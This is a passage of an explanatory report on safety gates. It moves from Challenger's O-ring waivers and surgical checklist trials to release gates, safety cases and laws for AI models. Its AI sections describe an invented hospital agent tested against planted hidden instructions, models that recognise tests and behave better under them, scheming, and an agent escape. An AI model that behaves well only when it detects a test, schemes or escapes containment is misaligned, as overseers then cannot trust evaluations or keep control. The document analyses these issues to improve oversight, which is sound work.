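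Mulloy had also placed the constraint on the nozzle joints, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Marshall tracked the field joints in a separate problem report that carried no constraint, although one Marshall document says the constraint applied to all O-ring problems. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not placed one on the field joints, since they relied on much the same analysis that had proved wrong for the nozzle. He replied that the primary O-rings in the field joints had always sealed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his managers that July that a field joint could fail in the same way as the nozzle joint and that its backup O-ring might not seal.

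In December 1985, Thiokol asked to close the O-ring reports while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Thiokol's Brian Russell testified that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. Asked why he had proposed closing an unsolved one, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but it led the quality staff who should have raised the constraint at the final review to believe there was nothing to raise.

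NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the Shuttle programme's managers in Houston. The Rogers Commission found that neither those managers nor headquarters knew about the constraint or the six waivers. It also found no mention of the O-rings in the several inches of paper from the readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight.

### How the damage came to seem normal

The Commission concluded that NASA accepted more and more risk because it had "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this to Russian roulette. Six safe flights under a waiver are weak evidence of safety, because even if each had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, all six would have returned safely 53% of the time.

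The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident as a case of misconduct. She recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she picked the three most controversial rule violations the Commission had alleged and found that each decision had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident was a mistake and called the process behind it the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from what they expected.

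Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three kinds of warning that failed to alarm the engineers. Some were *mixed*, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest remedy had worked. Some were *weak*, because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Others had become *routine*, and damage that recurred as predicted seemed to confirm that the engineers understood it. NASA did stop flights for problems that were plainly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine.

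The readiness reviews could have broken the pattern, but each level relied on the analysis from the level below. In February 1985, after the coldest launch to that point, an 18-page briefing on the O-rings warned that low temperature made leaks past the primary ring more likely. By the time it reached headquarters, the briefing was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything because summaries are supposed to leave things out.

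*NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, says the Commission's members took "waiver" to mean that managers were recklessly setting requirements aside, when at NASA a waiver was a formal process. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the programme's managers never heard about the constraint, even though NASA's own rules required that they be told.

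Even so, Vaughan's account fits what happened next better than blaming a few bad managers does. After Challenger, NASA suspended flights for almost three years and redesigned the field joint, and the managers responsible for the decision were transferred or retired early. But in 2003 the Shuttle Columbia was lost after foam struck its wing, a kind of damage that NASA had seen for years and had also come to accept. At NASA, the sixth waiver for the same fault was as easy to get as the first and needed the same signature. Each repeat waiver should instead be harder to get than the first and need a more senior signature.

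On the night before Challenger's launch, managers considered whether cold weather had made seal damage worse. They compared only the flights with damage and saw no clear pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage. The joint temperature for Challenger was about 31 degrees.

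### Do mandatory stops reduce harm?

The same kind of omission makes it hard to judge safety gates in general. People study accidents and famous stops, but rarely compare similar work done with and without a gate. Surgery is an exception. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist requires the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause, the team confirms things aloud, such as the patient's identity and the place to cut. The checklist is a light gate, since the team checks itself and needs no outside approval to continue, but hospitals have used it on enough patients for researchers to measure outcomes.

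*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals adopted the checklist. The hospitals were in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi, London and Ifakara in Tanzania. MDedge's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths* put the average fall in complications at 36%. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared patients in the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, which the province had made mandatory.

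An *odds ratio* below 1 means that the outcome became less common. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% (0.66 to 0.76) |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% (0.60 to 0.70) |
| Odds ratio for death | 0.53 (0.34 to 0.82) | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
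| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% (3.76 to 3.96) |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% (3.71 to 3.92) |
| Odds ratio for complications | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

(The 2009 odds ratios are simple arithmetic on the published rates. They treat every patient as independent, so the true intervals are wider.)

The studies clearly disagree about complications, and the Ontario study was large enough to rule out a drop similar to the one reported in 2009. They disagree less about deaths than the headlines suggested. Ontario's result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the small fall it found was real, there were about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Reliably detecting a change that small would take nearly 300,000 operations in each period, so the lack of a significant change doesn't show that there was no effect.

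One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, argued this in an editorial. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, he doubted the hospitals' own reports of perfect compliance. He is probably right to doubt them, but faked checks can't easily explain the whole gap. If the checklist cuts complications by 36% whenever a team uses it properly, then even a fall of about 10%, the favourable end of Ontario's interval, would mean that only about 28% of operations could have benefited. In more than seven operations in ten, the team would have had to fake the checks or have been doing them already.

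Another explanation is that the 2009 study measured more than the checklist's effect. Neither study had a comparison group over the same months, so anything else that improved at the eight hospitals would look like an effect of the checklist. Hospitals that volunteer for a trial may also try harder than hospitals ordered to use the checklist. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, notes that hospitals often introduced teamwork training with the checklist, so the two effects are hard to separate. Only four of the 25 studies had a comparison group over the same period.

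A third possibility is that the checklist helps most where care starts out worse. The same review found significantly fewer deaths in three-quarters of the studies from developing countries and in none from developed ones. However, a researcher on the 2009 study said the checklist had a visible impact at every site, including London, Seattle and Auckland (*Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third*, Harvard Gazette, 2009). Counting significant results is also a crude method, because a small study in a country with few surgical deaths will usually find no significant reduction in deaths even if the checklist works.

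Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell in four of 18 and rose in one. The reviewers did not calculate an average effect because pooling weak studies of such different kinds could produce a precise but wrong number. A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, covered 13 studies published up to 2021, none of them a randomised trial.

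In a trial at two Norwegian hospitals, published by Haugen and colleagues in 2015, surgical departments started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, a drop of 8.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.3 to 10.5). Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. The random order makes it much less likely that some general improvement explains the result. However, the trial covered only two hospitals, and the staff knew when they were using the checklist.

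A pause that includes real checks probably prevents some complications, but ordering every hospital to pause probably achieves far less. There is still too little evidence to tell whether pausing reduces deaths in well-equipped hospitals.

### Why the industrial cases give no such number

Researchers in Ontario studied more than 200,000 operations, with about seven deaths per thousand, and still couldn't determine whether the checklist saved lives. The nuclear and Shuttle cases provide far less data. Vogtle Unit 3 is a single reactor that has never had a serious accident, so its record can't show whether its gate made a difference. The Shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last flight.

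Even with more cases, the effect of a stop would be hard to measure, because companies stop after something has gone badly wrong, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one whatever anybody does. Companies also change many things during a stop. Boeing's new software, the separated wires and the simulator training were all introduced together, so nobody can tell from the MAX's record since 2020 what each contributed, or what a shorter grounding would have done. The FAA and Boeing came closer to an experiment when they took alternate weeks signing certificates for eight months, but that varied who signed, not whether an inspection took place.

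The industrial cases do offer calculations about single faults, such as the FAA's forecast of 15 fatal accidents if the MAX fleet went unrepaired and the estimate of a one in two million chance of core damage from Vogtle's cabinets. Both figures are model forecasts, and the second came from the company that wanted a lower penalty. But if they are even roughly right, the benefit of stopping varies so much between faults that an average across industries would be little use to someone deciding whether to stop.

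## What carries over to AI deployment

Both the developer and the *deployer* of an AI model could set safety gates for it. The developer trains the model and decides when to release it. The deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, connects the model to its own systems and decides what the model may do there. They need different gates because the deployer usually can't see how the developer trained the model, and the developer can't see what the model does to a hospital's records.

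### What each practice would require

| Practice | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Write down, before a training run or a release, which results would stop it | Write down, before the model gets access to a system, which errors it may make there and how often |
| Authority to stop | Name people who can halt a run at any hour without asking the product team | Name people on every shift who can cut off the model, and keep a way of working without it |
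| Deficiency reports | Record each failure with the model version, the criterion and the person who must act | Do the same, and send the developer any failure that may come from the model |
| Testing again after a fix | Repeat the failed test on new cases, and any other test that the fix could affect | Also repeat its own tests when the developer changes the model |
| Independent release | Have someone outside the project approve the next stage | Have someone who isn't responsible for the project's deadline approve live access |

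OpenAI already does some of this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on advanced AI, describes test scores, set in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds what it considers acceptable. It also records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning. Deployers should ask for this list of changes so they know when to test again. The criteria are less strict than they appear, though, because OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

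The authority to stop using a model is of little use to a deployer that can't manage without it, as hospitals found with the recalled Alaris pumps. A hospital that lets an AI agent take over its record-keeping should keep enough staff who can do the work by hand, and occasionally practise switching to manual records.

Deficiency reports need one change to work for AI. A nuclear builder has to find the cause of every significant fault, but AI researchers often can't tell what in a model's training made it misbehave. If a developer had to keep each report open until it knew the cause, its staff would soon be tempted to invent causes. It would be better to let the developer close a report with no known cause once it has built and tested a safeguard outside the model that works whatever the cause, like the Therac-25's beam cut-off.

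The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that an independent team verify a system and collect its own test data. It also suggests that several teams write the requirements separately, since agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are sound. If the teams disagree, at least one has probably overlooked something.

### A gate record for a hospital agent

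In an invented example, an AI agent reads doctors' notes in a heart clinic and proposes changes to patients' medication lists. Staff have so far entered the changes themselves, and the hospital now wants the agent to write them into the records. The hospital set the criteria before testing began.

| Check | Criterion | First result | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | The records system blocks 200 of 200 forbidden changes | 200 | 200 |
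| Stop control | Staff cut off the agent within 30 seconds in 10 of 10 drills | 10 | 10 |
| Undo | Staff restore 100 of 100 changed entries | 100 | 100 |
| Right patient | No change to the wrong record in 3,000 tasks | 4 (fail) | 0, on new tasks |
| Medication | At least 990 of 1,000 entries match a pharmacist's | 993 | Not repeated |
| Hidden instructions | The agent obeys none of 500 commands planted in documents | 0 | Not repeated |
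| Trial without writing | At least 990 of 1,000 proposals for real patients match what staff entered, and none is for the wrong patient | Not started | 992, none for the wrong patient |

The failed test led to the following deficiency report and, later, a release.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | Day 7: the agent changed the wrong patient's record in 4 of 3,000 tasks |
| Pattern | All four were among the 40 tasks in which a doctor opened another patient's record before the agent had finished |
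| Root cause | The software around the model looked up the patient when it saved the change, not when the task began |
| Fix | The software stores the patient's number at the start, and the records system rejects a change for any other number |
| Similar faults | The appointment tool had the same fault, and engineers corrected it |
| Tests repeated | Access limits, stop control, undo and right patient, the last on 3,000 new tasks, 600 of them with a change of patient |
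| Tests carried over | Medication and hidden instructions, because the model, its instructions and the descriptions of its tools are the same |
| Report closed | Day 20, by the clinical safety officer |
| Release | Day 35, signed by the clinical safety officer, who does not report to the project's manager |
| Limits | Heart clinic only, and a doctor confirms each change. The release lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the model, its instructions or its tools change |

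The overall error rate was 0.13%, but the rate was 10% in tasks where the doctor switched patients. The project team could have added "check the patient's name" to the model's instructions, and the agent might well have passed on a second attempt. But the software would still have looked up the patient at the wrong moment. The new instruction would also have changed the text that the model reads in every task, so the hospital would have had to repeat every test. Even after the proper fix, zero errors in 600 switches shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.5%, so the block in the records system is more reassuring than the test result.

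The hospital spent two days testing the access limits, the stop control and the undo function first, because they limit the damage if a later test goes wrong. It then ran three tests in parallel on copies of records, where a mistake couldn't hurt anyone. They checked whether the agent chose the right patient, handled medication correctly and resisted hidden instructions, and took 5, 10 and 8 days respectively. The 14-day trial with real patients could start only after the agent had passed every test. The fault added eight days to a sequence that would otherwise have taken 26. Running the checks one after another would have taken 39 days, even without the fault.

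A deployer can generally run checks in parallel as long as none of them gives the model new access, and should put a gate wherever the model gains new access.

### Nobody can fully specify a general model

Engineers can write down everything a water pump has to do, but nobody can do this for a model that answers any question. The National Academies explain that for software built by machine learning, the data take the place of a specification. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Much of their discussion concerns systems with far narrower tasks than a chatbot, such as the cameras of self-driving cars, so the problem is worse for general models.

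A deployer can avoid much of this problem by specifying the use instead of the model. The National Academies describe how engineers can divide the use into scenarios, set stricter error limits where errors do more harm, and add a detector that stops the system from operating outside its intended conditions. The hospital's criteria similarly cover medication lists in one clinic, regardless of what else the model can do.

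A developer that sells a model to everyone can't narrow the task like this. It can test for a list of dangers, such as help with weapons, but good results are no evidence about dangers missing from the list. The deployer, meanwhile, has to assume that the unfamiliar cases in the tests resemble those that will turn up later, and according to the National Academies, nobody can check this before deployment. The Academies want engineers to keep watching for new situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. The hospital's release expires after 90 days for the same reason.

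### Harm before release, and the debate about safety cases

A gate at release would have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack, so a developer also needs gates before training runs and before it gives a model new tools. Many researchers want developers to present a safety case at these gates, but they disagree about what it should contain.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe a safety case as a document for major "go/no go" decisions. The developer states an objective, argues that the system meets it, supplies evidence and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds. A reviewer checks the document before it goes to the decision-maker. The paper sketches a case in which the objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. Demonstrating this by observation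 would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the developer has to argue for it in some other way, for instance by showing that the model isn't capable of causing one.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI safety cases mostly justify a release after the fact. The developer tests the finished model, finds nothing seriously wrong and calls it safe. The authors argue that aerospace systems are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They therefore think a safety case should begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. The developer would keep a *hazard log*, a list of possible sources of harm with the action taken on each, and a named *risk owner* would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For example,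 before training, managers would consider whether to leave some biology out of the data, or whether a more powerful design is worth having if it makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

This criticism is fair for much of the field but slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who mention that some safety cases start before development and that one could inform the decision to begin a training run. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the next. OpenAI's guidelines, which call for a safety case before a major training run, seem to conflict with this objection. A single safety case that the developer updates at every gate would satisfy both.

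Catastrophic risks are difficult for either approach. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction appears infinite. They turn to a British principle that requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This seems to help little, because hardly any cost is out of proportion to preventing extinction. A fixed limit like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch at least gives a reviewer grounds to refuse a system that exceeds it.

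There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics think they give false assurance. OpenAI's safety case did not prevent the September escape, but because it stated its assumptions, people could tell afterwards which one had failed. Safety cases are therefore much more useful for AI as lists of assumptions for other people to challenge than as proof that a model is safe.

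### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a water pump, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Apollo Research had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In an August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

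Suppose an agent exceeds its limits in 2% of real tasks, but recognises when it is being tested in nine tests out of ten and stays within its limits in those. The testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, and the agent will pass a criterion of 0.5% even though its real rate is four times as high. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.2%.

The same problem affects evidence that a repair has worked. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which a training method cut *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) from over 10% to under 1%. But OpenAI and Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better partly because it recognised the tests.

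A failed test still counts even when a pass is weak evidence. Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. The hospital's trial used real patients and real notes, so almost the only sign of a test was that nothing the agent wrote was saved. Some safeguards don't depend on the model's behaviour. The records system, for example, rejects the wrong patient's number whether or not the model detects that it is being watched. A gate should rely more on these safeguards as a model gets more access.

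### Retraining and frequent updates

Replacing a seal leaves the rest of a pump unchanged, but retraining can change every parameter in a model. Earlier test passes are then weak evidence about the new version, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. The safest rule is to repeat every test after retraining. This is practical for automated tests, because computers can run thousands of them overnight, but much harder for tests that need pharmacists or skilled attackers.

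In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues let the developer state in advance how much the system can change before it needs a new safety case. Their example allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and software around the model, and for further training with about a tenth of the original computing power. Such limits are easy to enforce, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on ten harmful examples could undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

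OpenAI uses a different trigger for models covered by the EU's law. It updates its published risk assessment if it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed what the model can do. This trigger is closer to the real concern, but OpenAI decides which changes count as material.

Zhao argues in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* that certification that takes years can't keep up with developers who release new versions every week or even every day. Zhao proposes continuous assurance instead, in which each dataset and model carries a machine-readable claim that lists what was measured, the result, where the evidence is and exactly which file the claim covers. When a developer changes one part, software repeats only the checks that depend on it and blocks the release if any result breaks the policy. Experts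 sign off on questions that can't be settled by measurement, such as ethics.

This differs less from staged gates than it sounds, since the software applies a gate to every release. The method is useful mainly because it makes tests easy to repeat. Zhao demonstrates it on a single chatbot, and the example also shows what can go wrong when nobody looks at the numbers. The developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to 8,000 that are 95% accurate, and the software calculates a combined accuracy of 92%. Half of the 800 faulty documents are among the 2,000 new ones, so a user who asks about the new topics is four times as likely to get a faulty document as one who asks about the old topics.

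Later in the example, monitoring finds that the chatbot's error rate has risen from 2% to 5%, and the software automatically restores the previous version. But the likely cause is that users have started asking about topics the documents cover badly, and the previous version probably has the same gap. An automatic gate can stop a release faster than a committee can, but someone still has to find out what caused the errors.

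A developer could let software approve updates that pass every automated test and leave the model's access unchanged, and require human approval for updates that give the model new access. The FDA's change control plans divide medical device updates in a similar way.

### Laws that could make gates binding

The EU's AI Act contains the widest set of these duties. It applies most of them to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that only keeps records might not count as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must check that it meets the law's requirements, in most cases without an outside examiner. The system must log events automatically. If the maker has reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. A deployer that suspects danger must stop using the system and tell the authorities.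 A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

For the most capable general models, the European Commission can demand that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026, but developers don't need its permission to release a model.

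In the United States, states have legislated first. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Both are deficiency-reporting laws, and neither sets up a gate before release.

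Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government halt a company's AI work. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess developers and could suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has offered a weaker draft, under which only a federal judge could halt a model, and only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft would bar any other agency from suspending a model. Anthropic may have its own experience in mind, since the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in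 June 2026.

Imminent danger is a strict standard. Southern Nuclear was right to fix the cables at Vogtle before they met it. A safety gate has to work before a problem becomes an emergency, so a power limited to imminent danger can't serve as one.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down its systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". As written, it would apparently not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test of an unreleased model and which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

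### Approval before release

Under the FDA's approach, a company needs a regulator's permission before it may sell a product. The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in November 2026, comes fairly close to this approach. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or weapons, and it could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations.

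If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, unlike a builder at a nuclear hold point. Models would therefore pass this gate by default if the NSA had too few staff or too many models to review.

Other proposals are stricter. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Senate negotiators have also discussed a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply earlier, stopping the training of advanced systems until a new federal department was fully staffed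 and had written safety rules. That would prevent harm during training, but developers could do nothing to meet the condition for restarting.

The argument for requiring permission in advance is that nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, points out that insurance and compensation funds are based on the assumption that money can make up for the harm. The argument is convincing for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but much less so for an agent that misfiles a patient's note, because the hospital can restore the record.

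Opponents warn that delays would weaken American companies against foreign rivals. A 60-day review could use up much of a company's lead. But if all American companies had to wait, they wouldn't fall behind each other, so the objection is about competition from developers abroad. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing.

Lorica (2026) raises a harder objection in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* when he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough to help build its successor. He is wary of new regulation and would rather apply existing laws in each industry. The FDA can set criteria and judge safety for medical devices because each device has an intended use and doctors can compare its results with what happened to patients. A general model has no single intended use, so a regulator that approved one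 as "safe" would be claiming more than anyone can test.

Regulators could avoid this problem by approving particular uses under each industry's existing rules, and reviewing the model itself only for a few abilities that could cause a catastrophe and for whether the developer can contain it. This review would miss most ordinary harms. If the law had also covered training, though, the review would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to ask in September whether the agent could reach the internet.

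Congress may take the subject up again in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to keep stricter state laws in force and to require audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to pass a bill in the House but well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.
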